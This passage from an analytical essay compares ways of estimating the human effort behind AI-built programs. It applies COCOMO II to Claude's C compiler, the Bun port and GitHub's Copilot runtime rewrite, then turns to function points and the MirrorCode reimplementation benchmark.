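PM = A × Size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

E = B + 0.01 × (sum of the scale factors)

PM is the effort in person-months. Size is in thousands of logical lines of code, excluding libraries, operating systems and, in most cases, test programs. A is a productivity constant. USC fitted it to a database of 161 projects and got 2.94, so a project of 1,000 lines with nominal ratings should take 2.94 person-months. The value depends on the data and the version of the formula, and another guide, the *COCOMO Reference Manual*, gives 2.45.

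The exponent E determines how fast effort grows with size. If E is exactly 1, twice the lines take twice the effort. If it is higher, large projects take more effort per line. USC Center for Software Engineering gives two main reasons for this: more people have to communicate, and more parts have to fit together. B is 0.91, and five scale factors add to it:

| Scale factor | What it rates | Very low | Nominal | Extra high |
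|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness | Familiarity of this kind of product | 6.20 | 3.72 | 0 |
| Flexibility | Freedom to depart from set requirements | 5.07 | 3.04 | 0 |
| Architecture and risk resolution | How far early design has settled the main risks | 7.07 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Team cohesion | How well everyone involved cooperates | 5.48 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Process maturity | How disciplined the organisation's methods are | 7.80 | 4.68 | 0 |
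| Sum | | 31.62 | 18.97 | 0 |
| Resulting E | | 1.226 | 1.100 | 0.910 |

Doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.14 with nominal ratings, 2.34 with the worst ratings, and 1.88 with the best.

The 17 effort multipliers depend on ratings of features of the product, the computer platform, the staff and the project. A nominal rating gives a multiplier of 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged. A team of programmers at the 90th percentile has a multiplier of 0.76, which cuts the estimate by 24 per cent, and a team at the 15th percentile has a multiplier of 1.34, which raises it by 34 per cent.

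### The compiler and the port at nominal ratings

For the compiler, the formula gives 2.94 × 100^1.0997, or about 465 person-months. The manual's schedule formula gives the durations and staff numbers below.

| | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | 535,000 lines |
| Effort | 465 person-months | 2,940 person-months |
| In person-years | 39 | 245 |
| Normal schedule | 26 months | 47 months |
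| Average staff | 18 | 63 |

Bun has 5.4 times as many lines as the compiler, but the formula gives it 6.3 times the effort because E is above 1. So far, the effort estimates are little more than line counts with a small penalty for size.

COCOMO estimates effort less precisely than the figures suggest. Its manual gives 466 person-months for a 100,000-line project in one example, where the exponent E is 1.10, and 587 in another, where E is 1.15 to represent an average large project. Raising the exponent by 0.05 adds about a quarter to the estimate. The line counts for the two feats also aren't of logical lines. If there were three logical lines for every four physical ones, as in the C function that finds the largest number, both estimates would fall by 27 per cent.

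### Changing the ratings

An estimator rates complexity by taking, in the manual's words, a "subjective weighted average" across five areas: control, computation, devices, data and user interface. A compiler has a lot of recursive code, which rates very high for control, but most of its arithmetic is simple and it has hardly any user interface. Raters could therefore reasonably disagree about whether its overall complexity is nominal (a multiplier of 1) or very high (1.34).

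The reliability rating depends on what would happen if the software failed. As a research demonstration, Carlini's compiler would rate very low, with a multiplier of 0.82, because a failure would be a slight inconvenience. If somebody used it to build software for medical devices, a failure could risk lives and the multiplier would be 1.26. With nominal complexity and very low reliability, the estimate is 382 person-months. With complexity and reliability both rated very high, it is 786 for the same code. Part of that difference is legitimate, since code that has to be more reliable needs more testing, but an evaluator can't determine the required reliability from the code alone.

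The complexity and reliability ratings can't reverse the order of the feats by themselves. Even if a rater gave the compiler the highest values for both (1,020 person-months) and Bun the lowest (1,760), Bun's estimate would still be higher. All 17 multipliers together have a much larger effect and can make the highest estimate for a program of a given size roughly 2,000 times the lowest. No real project would have every rating at one extreme, but small errors also compound. If ten multipliers are each 10 per cent too high, the estimate is too high by a factor of 2.6.

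### Adapted and translated code

The estimate of 2,940 person-months is for writing all of Bun from scratch, and Claude translated it. For adapted code, COCOMO II converts the existing lines into a smaller number of equivalent new lines. The percentage that counts as new is

0.4 × (design changed) + 0.3 × (code changed) + 0.3 × (integration and testing)

where each term in brackets is a percentage, and the last compares the integration and testing needed with what new software of that size would need. The port kept Bun's design, changed every line and had to pass the full test suite. Plausible values are therefore 0, 100 and 100, which make each old line worth 60 per cent of a new one.

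Having to understand the old code adds a further penalty of 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on how clear the code is. This penalty is multiplied by a number from 0, for someone who works with the code daily, to 1, for a complete stranger. Sumner would incur no penalty, but a stranger would incur 30 points if the code was reasonably well structured, so each line would count as 90 per cent of a new one. The estimate changes by more than half depending on whether the worker is Sumner or Claude.

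The manual treats automatically translated code separately and assigns it a rate of 2,400 statements per person-month. This rate comes from a single case study of a COBOL system, in which a tool translated 80 per cent of the code, or 13,131 statements. The project took 35 person-months, whereas the ordinary formula had predicted 152.

| How to treat the port | Person-months | Multiple of the compiler's 465 |
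|---|---|---|
| All new code | 2,940 | 6.3 |
| Adapted by a stranger to Bun | 2,620 | 5.6 |
| Adapted by someone who knows Bun | 1,680 | 3.6 |
| 80 per cent translated automatically, the rest adapted by someone who knows Bun | 465 | 1.0 |
| All translated automatically | 223 | 0.5 |

The estimated effort for the port can therefore be over six times that for the compiler, or half of it, depending on whether Claude counts as an automatic translator. It doesn't if the question is how long people would have needed without AI. If an evaluator treats Claude as a tool, it does, but the compiler should then be treated the same way. The manual's rule for generated code is to count the instructions given to the generator instead of its output. If Carlini's prompts came to 2,000 lines, for example, the estimate for the compiler would be about 6 person-months at nominal ratings, and the port's would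 again be far higher. The manual dates from 2000, and it can't be used to decide which treatment is right for a tool that writes whole programs.

### GitHub's rebuild and its engineer's estimate

In 2026 GitHub rebuilt the runtime of Copilot, its AI programming assistant. The runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), coding agents wrote most of the new version, which has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, in about 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000. Stephen Toub led the port while teammates connected it to other software and reviewed the work. Unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, GitHub's engineers replaced the old TypeScript program piece by piece. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port involved 128 pull requests (batches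 of changes submitted for review), and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

At nominal ratings, 800,000 lines come to about 4,580 person-months, or 380 person-years. The schedule formula spreads this over four and a half years with an average of 86 people. Toub's own estimate is far lower. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes him as writing that before AI agents the project would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". He didn't give the size of the team. If it had ten people, his estimate would be 10 to 20 person-years, and the formula's would be 19 to 38 times as large. The two estimates could agree only if the team had at least 190 people.

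Sumner's estimate for Bun, three engineers for about a year, is even further from the formula's 245 person-years.

Part of the gap exists because both projects were ports. As Danjou, in *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, puts it, a port means "re-expressing decisions that were already made". People would also probably have written fewer lines than the agents did, and both companies have strong engineers with good tools. These considerations can bring GitHub's figure down a long way:

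| Assumption added at each step | Person-years |
|---|---|
| 800,000 new lines at nominal ratings | 380 |
| People would have written half as many lines | 178 |
| Each line counts as 60 per cent of a new one, because the design exists | 102 |
| Very high ratings for analysts, programmers and tools | 43 |

A team of 21 could do 43 person-years of work in two years, which is close to what Toub describes. But this match doesn't independently support his estimate, because the assumptions were chosen with that estimate in mind. An evaluator who expected 200 person-years could have stopped at the second step.

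The formula's age could account for some of the remaining gap. USC calibrated it on projects from 2000 or earlier, before programmers had today's online libraries and automated testing services. At nominal ratings, it gives a rate of about 175 lines per person-month for an 800,000-line project, or nine per working day, including time for design, testing and documentation. To port Bun in a year, three engineers would each have to produce about 780 lines per working day. That is fast even for translation, so the gap may also be partly due to Sumner's estimate being too low.

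Both engineers made their estimates after watching AI agents do the job in weeks, and neither estimate can be checked, since no company will now port the same program by hand. Both also work for companies that sell the tools they used, which gives them a reason to overstate how long people would have taken. Yet their estimates are far lower than the formula's. That makes it more likely that the nominal estimates are too high for ports like these, though not that they are 20 or 80 times too high.

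### How well the formulas have predicted effort

*An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (Kemerer, 1986; journal version 1987), the classic test of such formulas, also found large overestimates. Kemerer collected data on 15 finished projects from a national computer consulting firm. The projects averaged about 200,000 lines, and most were business systems written in COBOL. He compared the estimates from four formulas with the effort the firm had recorded.

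Kemerer's main error measure was the difference between estimated and actual effort, as a percentage of actual effort. If a project took 100 person-months and the formula gave 700, the error was 600 per cent. An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent, so very large average errors must come from overestimates. Kemerer found average errors between 85 and 772 per cent, with many between 500 and 600 per cent. An estimate that is seven times the actual effort can't support a claim that two feats are equal within a factor of 5, unless the estimate for the other feat is wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

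The best argument for the formulas is that their errors are often similar within one set of projects. Two of the four formulas, COCOMO and SLIM, used lines of code. (SLIM assumes that staffing rises and then falls over the life of a project; see Boehm et al., *Software development cost estimation approaches*.) The other two, function points and ESTIMACS, did not, and they had smaller errors, which Kemerer attributed to their origin in business software like the firm's. But estimates from COCOMO and SLIM correlated more closely with actual effort. After calibration, the best formula accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in effort among the 15 projects.

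For comparing two feats, that matters more than the size of the average error, because if both estimates are six times too high, their ratio is still correct. Kemerer warned that he had counted lines after the projects were over, which is easier than predicting them. That is a problem for project planners, but not for an evaluator, who has the finished code. A more serious limitation is that all 15 projects came from one firm, so they can't show whether the formulas would correctly rank a COBOL payroll system against a compiler. Kemerer also concluded that none of the formulas captured the causes of productivity very well.

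COCOMO II did better on the data that USC used to build it. Its developers reported that estimates came within 30 per cent of actual effort for about 75 per cent of the 161 projects, and for about 80 per cent once they had fitted A separately for each organisation. These results probably overstate the formula's accuracy on new projects, because it was fitted to the same ones it was tested on, but the improvement from fitting A separately supports the manual's advice to recalibrate.

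To recalibrate A, an organisation takes at least five of its own finished projects and divides the actual effort of each by what the formula gives without A. The new A is the geometric mean of the results, which keeps one huge project from dominating. This works because an organisation tends to count lines in the same way, build similar products and hire similar people, and A absorbs any error that affects all its projects equally. A value of A from one organisation may therefore be badly wrong for another.

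### Expert estimates and differences between programmers

Asking an engineer to estimate effort is not clearly worse than using a formula. In 2004, Magne Jørgensen reviewed 15 studies that compared experts with formulas. Experts were more accurate in five, formulas were more accurate in five, and five found no clear difference. Experts have an advantage when they know something important that the formula doesn't include, such as whether a project already has a thorough test suite.

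But experts are inconsistent. In an experiment Stein Grimstad and Jørgensen reported in 2007, seven experienced software professionals estimated 60 tasks over three months. Six of the tasks appeared twice, and each person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71 per cent on average.

Experts are also subject to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In an experiment by Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook (2005), participants estimated how long the same project would take after some had read a guess of 2 months and others a guess of 20 months. The second group's estimates averaged more than twice the first group's. Toub and Sumner may have had a similar anchor, since each knew that the agents had finished within months or days. An evaluator could reduce this effect by asking engineers who know the original program but not how long the AI system took, and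 by collecting several estimates independently.

Estimates also depend on who the estimator imagines doing the work. In 1968 Harold Sackman and colleagues compared 12 experienced programmers and found that the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. Many claims about exceptional programmers come from this figure, but it compares people who worked under different conditions. Later analyses, including one by Lutz Prechelt in 1999, found much smaller typical differences.

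COCOMO II allows for a moderate difference between teams. A team of analysts at the 15th percentile needs twice as much effort as one at the 90th, and for programmers the factor is 1.8, which makes a combined factor of 3.5. Teams should differ less than individuals, because strong and weak members partly balance out. Still, a factor of 3.5 means that "ten person-years" is incomplete without a description of the people. Sumner specified three engineers "with full context on the codebase", whereas Toub referred only to a team.

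### Calibrating for AI-built software

An organisation that builds a lot of software with AI could try to calibrate COCOMO II on its own projects, but it would first have to decide what counts as effort. The simplest choice is the time people spent supervising the agents.

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 show how badly this works. Sumner spent 11 days on Bun. Toub worked on the Copilot runtime for 14.5 weeks. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a third project, in which three engineers started with no human-written code, directed agents for five months and ended up with about a million lines, including documentation. If every project has nominal ratings and only these engineers' time counts, the implied values of A are about 0.0006, 0.002 and 0.008. All three are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than 2.94, and the highest is 13 times the lowest. Some of the spread comes from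 leaving out reviewers and other colleagues. But supervision time also depends on how much the engineers choose to delegate, so it is a poor measure of how much work the agents did.

The cost of running the agents is more consistent:

| Project | AI cost | Lines of Rust | Cost per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | $20,000 | 100,000 | $200 |
| Bun | $165,000 | 780,000 | $210 |
| Copilot runtime | $120,000 | 800,000 | $150 |

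The three costs per line are within a factor of 1.4 of one another, although two projects were ports and the other was not. Using Bun's 535,000 lines of Zig instead raises its cost to about $310 per 1,000 lines and the spread to a factor of 2. Either way, cost seems to follow size quite closely. But three projects are too few to rely on, and they used different AI models at different prices. Bun's figure also excludes the work after the merge.

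A better calibration would use at least five projects by the same AI model with the same agent software, and would record both what the agents cost and how many hours people worked. It should include abandoned projects as well as finished ones. AI companies are well placed to collect these records, but they would have to start again whenever a new model changed the cost of the work, perhaps before they had completed five comparable projects with the old one.

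Some of the multipliers would have to change as well. COCOMO II has no rating for a test oracle. Its closest rating raises the estimate by up to 28 per cent for projects that need more test data, because somebody has to prepare the data. A large existing test suite, like Bun's, should instead lower the estimate, probably by a lot. The ratings for staff experience are also hard to apply to an AI model that knows a programming language thoroughly but has never seen the project.

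Even a well-calibrated formula would estimate a feat's cost, not an AI system's chance of success. The compiler and the port of Bun cost about the same per line of Rust, although the compiler was probably harder for the model that wrote it.

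## Interface surface and function points

COCOMO II starts from lines of code, so any distortion in a line count carries over into its estimate. Function points instead measure a program from the outside, by what it does for its users. Interface surface is broader and covers all the outside behaviour a program must get right, such as commands, file formats, language rules and system calls (requests to the operating system).

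### Why Albrecht proposed function points

Allan Albrecht of IBM presented function points at a conference in 1979 as an alternative to line counts, which made it hard to compare teams that used different programming languages. Suppose one team writes a payroll program in assembly language in 10,000 lines and 20 months. Another team writes the same program in a more compact language in 2,500 lines and 10 months. The second team finished in half the time, but it produced 250 lines a month against the first team's 500.

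Both teams would get the same number of function points. Albrecht's *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, a draft guideline from August 1983, adds that a team can count function points as soon as it has designed the program's external behaviour, before anyone writes code, and that a user without technical training can check the result. By the time of the draft, 17 IBM sites had measured 191 projects, totalling 137,000 function points, 9 million lines of code and 830 work-years. On average, a function point took about 66 lines, and a work-year produced about 165 function points.

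### The counting procedure

A counter draws a boundary around the program and lists what crosses it, along with the data the program keeps. Each item belongs to one of five types and gets a low, average or high weight:

| Component | What it is | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External input | Data or a command from outside that changes stored data | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| External output | A report, message or other result | 4 | 5 | 7 |
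| External inquiry | A request that gets an immediate answer and changes nothing | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Internal logical file | A group of data that the program maintains | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| External interface file | A group of data that the program exchanges with other programs | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Each item's weight depends on how many kinds of data it contains and how many files it refers to. An output with 10 kinds of data rates low if it draws on one file, average if it draws on two or three, and high if it draws on more. The unadjusted total is the sum of the weights.

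The counter can then adjust the total for 14 general characteristics, such as heavy use or ease of installation. Each gets a rating from 0 to 5, and the multiplier is 0.65 plus 0.01 for each point, so it runs from 0.65 to 1.35. Albrecht's original method had no separate type for interface files, and its adjustment could change a total by only 25 per cent either way, according to yegor256's lecture slides, *Function Points*. InformIT's *Function Points* dates the individual complexity levels to 1984, although the 1983 draft already has them.

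### Counting gotree

gotree is an open-source toolkit for phylogenetic trees, which are diagrams of how species or genes are related. It has about 16,000 lines of Go and over 40 commands, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which describes a test of AI systems that uses gotree as one of its targets. A function point count requires several assumptions:

| Assumption | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
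| There are exactly 40 commands, each a single function | 40 functions |
| gotree keeps no data between runs | No internal files, and no external inputs, because an input has to change stored data |
| Each command computes its result instead of looking it up | 40 outputs and no inquiries |
| Each command reads one file and prints fewer than 20 kinds of data | Low weights: 40 × 4 = 160 |
| gotree exchanges two kinds of simple file, trees and tables | 2 × 5 = 10 |
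| **Unadjusted total** | **170** |

Another counter could reasonably treat the commands as inquiries, which lowers the total to 130, or as outputs of average complexity, which raises it to 210. A counter who ignores the rule about stored data and counts both a low-weight input and an output for every command would get 290, more than twice the lowest figure. The adjustment could also move the main count of 170 to anywhere between about 110 and 230.

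### Counting a C compiler

The C compiler that Claude agents wrote has about 100,000 lines, six times as many as gotree. It does a great deal of work, but little of it crosses the boundary. Even with the highest weight for every item, it gets few points:

| Item | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line options | External input | 6 |
| Errors and warnings | External output | 7 |
| C source code | External interface file | 10 |
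| Object code (instructions for the processor) | External interface file | 10 |
| **Unadjusted total** | | **33** |

This is already generous, because a compiler's options don't change any stored data. A counter could go further and treat object code and assembly code for each of the four processor types as separate files. That would bring the total to 103, still well below gotree's 170.

Function point analysis doesn't count parsing, type checking, all 15 optimisation passes or the choice of processor instructions. Albrecht's rules give no points for intermediate work files, so the compiler's internal representations earn none. Individual error messages don't count either if they share a format. "Complex processing", one of the 14 general characteristics, can add at most five percentage points to the multiplier.

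Albrecht designed function point analysis for business systems, where storing, retrieving and reporting data is most of the work. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990) describes it as suitable for management information systems but not for real-time or computation-intensive software. An evaluator who uses it to compare a compiler with a payroll system is applying it outside that range.

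### Feature points and COSMIC

In 1986 Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, introduced feature points to give credit for internal processing. The method adds algorithms as a sixth component, usually with a weight of 3 each. It also lowers the average weight of an internal file from 10 to 7 and uses average weights for everything else.

Under this method, the compiler gets 23 points for its four external items. If a counter finds 25 algorithms in it (15 optimisation passes and ten other stages), those algorithms add 75 points, for a total of 98. gotree gets 214 points for its outputs and files and another 120 for its algorithms, counted at one per command, for a total of 334. The counter would have to find 104 algorithms in the compiler for it to match gotree's total.

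To count a compiler's feature points, the counter has to decide what qualifies as an algorithm, and a single optimisation pass can contain dozens of separate rules. The compiler can score above or below gotree depending on how finely the counter divides the work. The counter also has to look inside the program, which loses the main advantage of Albrecht's function points. Two compilers with the same behaviour could get different totals because one has a more elaborate design.

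COSMIC, named after the international consortium that developed it, counts movements of data instead. Data can enter or leave a function, and the function can read data from storage or write to it. Each movement counts as one point. According to *Function Points COSMIC Field Trial*, close to 40 people from eight countries helped design the method, and the group published version 2.0 in November 1999. COSMIC is better than Albrecht's method for real-time software because it has no upper limit on the size of a function. A controller that handles signals from 50 sensors gets credit for all of them.

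COSMIC doesn't help with the compiler. Compiling a file takes four data movements, one each to receive the command, read the source, write the object code and report any messages. A gotree command that reads a tree and prints a result or an error also takes four, so the whole compiler counts as the same size as a single gotree command. Treating each optimisation pass as a separate component with data going in and out would add 30 points to the compiler's count, but gotree would still have 160. COSMIC's designers intended it for business and real-time software and excluded software that consists mainly of complicated algorithms.

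### How closely trained counters agree

In *Reliability of Function Points Measurement, A Field Experiment*, Kemerer (1993) studied whether different people get the same function point count for the same program. Connolley's thesis, which Kemerer supervised, gives detailed results from an experiment at 25 organisations. Most of the programs were accounting or finance systems. For 29 of them, two people at the same organisation counted independently with the same manual.

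On average, each count was 10.3 per cent away from the mean of its pair, so the two counters differed by about 21 per cent of the mean. For a program of average size, 582 function points, one would count about 522 and the other about 642. The correlation between the paired counts was 0.91. The counters agreed much more closely than critics of function points had expected, and easily well enough for a tolerance of a factor of two.

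The counters agreed less about the individual components. The average error was 12 per cent for external outputs but 35 per cent for inquiries and 48 per cent for interface files. Some of these errors cancelled out in the totals, because a counter who put an item under the wrong type usually still gave it some points. The compiler's total would probably be less reliable, because it has few items for errors to average out over and interface files supply 20 of its 33 points.

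Other evidence on agreement is mixed. Connolley cites a 1990 experiment by Graham Low and Ross Jeffery in which 22 experienced people counted two small programs from written specifications. The standard deviations were 46 and 34 per cent of the mean, perhaps partly because the counters didn't all use the same rules. Jones writes in *Read About the Universal Software Metric* that certified counters usually come within 5 per cent of each other. Jones is a leading advocate of function points, but certification could well have improved agreement since 1990, when the people in Connolley's study averaged a day and a half of formal training.

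Even if people agreed perfectly on the size of each project, the effort needed for projects of the same size could still vary widely. Connolley also reports data that Charles Behrens published in 1983 on 24 development projects. In 1981, effort ranged from 2.1 to 23.4 working hours per function point, a factor of 11. Shape of Code's *Accuracy of Function Point estimates* (2023) concludes that cost estimates from function points are less accurate than ordinary time estimates, even when the counts are consistent.

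### Converting lines into function points

Counting by hand is slow. Jones gives a typical speed of 500 function points a day and notes that hardly anyone counts systems of more than 10,000. Estimators therefore often divide the number of lines by a standard figure for the programming language, a shortcut called backfiring. The COCOMO II manual's table gives 128 lines per function point for C, 55 for C++ and 53 for Java. It dates from 2000, before Go and Rust existed, so an evaluator has to borrow a figure from another language:

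| | At C's rate | At Java's rate | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (100,000 lines) | 781 | 1,887 | 33 |
| gotree (16,000 lines) | 125 | 302 | 170 |
| Compiler ÷ gotree | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0.19 |

The converted figures for gotree are within a factor of two of the direct count, but those for the compiler are 24 to 57 times too high, if the direct count is right. The ratio between the programs is 6.25 in both converted columns, the same as the ratio of their line counts, because the language figure cancels out. The conversion therefore adds no information about what either program does.

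If the evaluator uses different rates for the two languages, the size comparison depends on which rate from the table each language gets. The compiler comes out 14.5 times as large as gotree with C++'s rate for Rust and C's rate for Go, but only 2.7 times as large with the rates swapped, and there is no obvious way to choose between the two assignments.

Converting between function points and lines of code works better for the kind of software that function points were meant for. In 1983 Albrecht and John Gaffney tested the relationship on 17 business programs and found an average error of less than 19 per cent. But these were whole programs, in which errors can cancel out. In 1989 June Verner and colleagues looked at 392 separate parts of one application. Connolley reports that Albrecht's method predicted the number of lines to within 25 per cent for only 42 per cent of the screens and 27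 per cent of the reports.

### Trying to count interface surface

Function point analysis counts C source code as one item no matter how many language features the compiler supports, while interface surface would count each feature separately. So a compiler that handles all of C would have a larger interface surface than one that handles half of it, even though both take in source code and produce object code.

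The difficulty is in choosing what to count. Each obvious unit leaves something important out:

| Unit | Example | Count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language keywords | C, 2011 standard | 44 | The rules for combining them |
| Command flags | 40 commands with five on/off flags each | 200 | 1,280 possible combinations of flags |
| System calls | Linux on a 64-bit PC | About 370 | Variation within a call |
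| Shared tests | Web-platform tests | About 2 million | How similar many tests are |

Keywords are a poor unit because most of the work of supporting a language is in its rules. The word `static` has different effects inside and outside a function. Counting flags misses their interactions, since two flags may each work alone but fail together. System calls vary widely in size. `getpid` returns a single number, while `ioctl` passes thousands of different requests, each with its own format, to devices.

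Browser developers use the web-platform tests to check that their browsers follow the same standards. A test is probably the best unit of the four because it checks a particular behaviour, or a combination of behaviours if somebody has written a test for it. But the number of tests depends on how people wrote them. A large share of the web-platform tests cover old character encodings, sometimes one character at a time, so a browser can gain many passes from a few tables of characters. Another feature might take months to build and have only a hundred tests.

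It also makes little sense to add these units together, because nobody knows how many command flags are as hard to get right as one system call. Comparisons of interface surface are most reliable when both programs have the same kind of interface, such as two browsers tested on the same suite or two compilers tested on the same set of programs.

### Hyrum's law

The documentation for an interface leaves out some of the behaviour that users rely on. In what is now called Hyrum's law, Google software engineer Hyrum Wright observed that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whether or not they are documented.

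Suppose a program always prints a list of files alphabetically, though its manual doesn't specify an order. A user writes a script that relies on the first line being the first name alphabetically. A new version that prints the files in another order still matches the manual but breaks the script. The designers of Go tried to prevent this kind of dependence for maps (tables of keys and values). When a Go program loops over a map, the order varies at random, so programmers soon notice if their code relies on a particular order.

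The undocumented part of a C compiler's surface can be large. The C standard lists about 200 situations in which it sets no requirements for what a program does, and real programs sometimes rely on what GCC happens to do in those situations. The Linux kernel also uses many of GCC's additions to the language, and Bellard had to patch some of them out before his small compiler could build the kernel. An evaluator who counted only the rules in the C standard would miss both these behaviors and these additions.

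The effect grows with the number of users. Two programs with equally long manuals can have very different interface surfaces if one has a hundred users and the other has a million. Documentation can also overstate the surface, because some features have no users, but a builder replacing the program usually can't tell which ones.

### MirrorCode

One way to avoid counting is to test whether a builder can reproduce a program's whole interface surface. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, launched MirrorCode, a benchmark that does this for 25 existing programs. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression.

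Epoch AI gives an AI system the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run with any arguments but cannot read. The system can use this copy as a test oracle, but it has no access to the source code or the internet. It has to design its own version from scratch, unlike the copies of Claude that ported Bun, which could follow the original file by file.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average the AI system never sees 34 per cent of them, which prevents it from passing with a table of memorised answers. Epoch AI moves the finished code to a separate environment without the original program and compares the outputs character by character, including error messages. Any difference in any test means the task is unsolved. Exact matching covers some of the undocumented behaviour that Hyrum's law describes, and a mismatch in error messages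 can fail the task even though those messages add nothing to a function point count. But the tests compare only printed output, so a version that is much slower than the original or impossible to maintain could still pass.

The budgets are far larger than in most programming benchmarks, which often stop at $1 to $10 a task. The original study allowed a billion tokens per attempt, or more for the largest programs, and set no time limit. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's public leaderboard leaves out the small programs and tests the other 15 in two languages each, with three attempts limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days apiece. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

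At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, solving 56 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 per cent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent. At that pace, scores from June 2026 probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year.

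### The gotree result

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, an 8.5-fold range. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on an obscure command that changes date annotations. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably describes the result as near-perfect.

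Function points give a much higher estimate of the human effort. At the average rate of the IBM sites in 1983, gotree's 170 function points would take about a work-year. Programmers have better tools now, and the IBM figure includes deciding what the program should do, which a person copying gotree wouldn't have to do. These differences could explain much of the gap, but they also show that it's hard to estimate effort from a function point count without knowing the conditions of the work.

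The cost of gotree doesn't fit the earlier pattern for AI-built software either. The C compiler, Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime each cost between $150 and $210 per 1,000 lines of finished code, while gotree cost about $16 per 1,000 lines of the original program. Claude's version may differ in length, but it would have to be about a tenth as long as the original to reach the same rate. Cost per line can therefore vary much more between different kinds of projects than it does among those three.

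### Program size and success

Larger programs are harder to rebuild, at least when the standard is a perfect match. The Decoder reports that all the models it lists could reliably rebuild small programs, but none solved any of the largest. Models that failed still usually passed at least 90 per cent of the tests.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's claim that Opus 4.7 also "successfully reimplemented" pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. This seems to contradict The Decoder's report. Both could be right if Epoch AI doesn't class pkl as a large program, or if the paper counts a near-perfect version as a success, as it does with gotree. Across all models, the best run was perfect on 17 of the 25 programs and above 99 per cent on another four.

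The scoring rule explains part of the relationship between size and success. A long list of easy items, like the 400 data-entry forms, becomes hard when every one has to be right. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per test and independent errors, the chance of passing all 2,001 of gotree's tests would be 14 per cent.

Line count is an unreliable measure of interface surface. One target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders columns in a table, yet Clark gives its size as 87,000 lines. That figure presumably covers the whole qsv toolkit, of which column selection is a small part. Ranking the targets by line count would put qsv_select above pkl, which has to interpret an entire language.

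Difficulty also depends on the kind of behaviour required. AI systems struggled most with ruff, which checks Python code against more than 800 rules and reformats it. They also struggled with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library for authenticating email. ruff has an unusually wide interface surface, whereas a mathematics package may have a narrower one but needs more difficult computation behind each command. Function points fail to measure this kind of difficulty in a compiler.

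A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that most of the targets are collections of standalone functions with little architecture, so AI systems can rebuild them piece by piece. This fits a toolkit like gotree, whose 40 commands are more like the office system with 400 data-entry forms than like a compiler. It fits pkl less well, because the parts of a language interpreter have to work together. Clark is more impressed, stressing that the AI systems had to work out how an unfamiliar program behaved by using it.

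Features that work alone may not work in combination. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark from the company Weco AI, tests for this. For example, an AI system building a database can see separate tests for selecting, joining and grouping data, while hidden tests use all three in one query. The difference between the scores on the visible and hidden tests shows how much a count of working features overstates what would work for a user. MirrorCode's hidden tests may include such combinations, but Epoch AI didn't select them for that purpose.

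*ProgramBench* (2026), another test of rebuilding programs, rates the difficulty of its targets. It gives 3.5 to both 7-Zip, a file compressor, and jq, a tool for searching JSON data. Miller, which handles several data formats and has many commands, gets 5.3. If those ratings are right, a wide interface can make a program harder to rebuild than a compressor with complicated algorithms and few commands.

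### What the models may have seen before

Memorization may have affected all these results, because MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs whose source code was probably in the models' training data. A model that has memorized part of gotree has an advantage over an engineer who has never read it, and its task is closer to translation than it appears.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. AI systems rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them, and expects the abilities to carry over to unfamiliar code. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion. A screen for memorised text might miss a design that a model has learnt without memorising the code, as may have happened with the C compiler.

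Epoch AI has published 22 of the targets and kept three private, which makes it harder for developers to train future models on the tasks. A stronger test would use programs whose source code has never left the company that wrote them. Comparing an AI system's results on those programs with its results on public ones of similar size and type would give a direct estimate of how much prior exposure helps.

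## Rare bugs and the last few per cent of a project

CCC, the C compiler that Claude agents wrote, passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", and the best AI versions of gotree failed only one test in 2,001. Two programs that do equally well in tests can still differ greatly in quality, even when both look almost finished. When Carlini gave earlier Claude models the same compiler project, Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler, unlike CCC, couldn't build any large real program.

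### A few faults cause most failures

A fault is a mistake in a program, and a failure is an instance of the program doing something wrong. A fault causes a failure only when an input reaches it, so a program can contain many faults and rarely fail.

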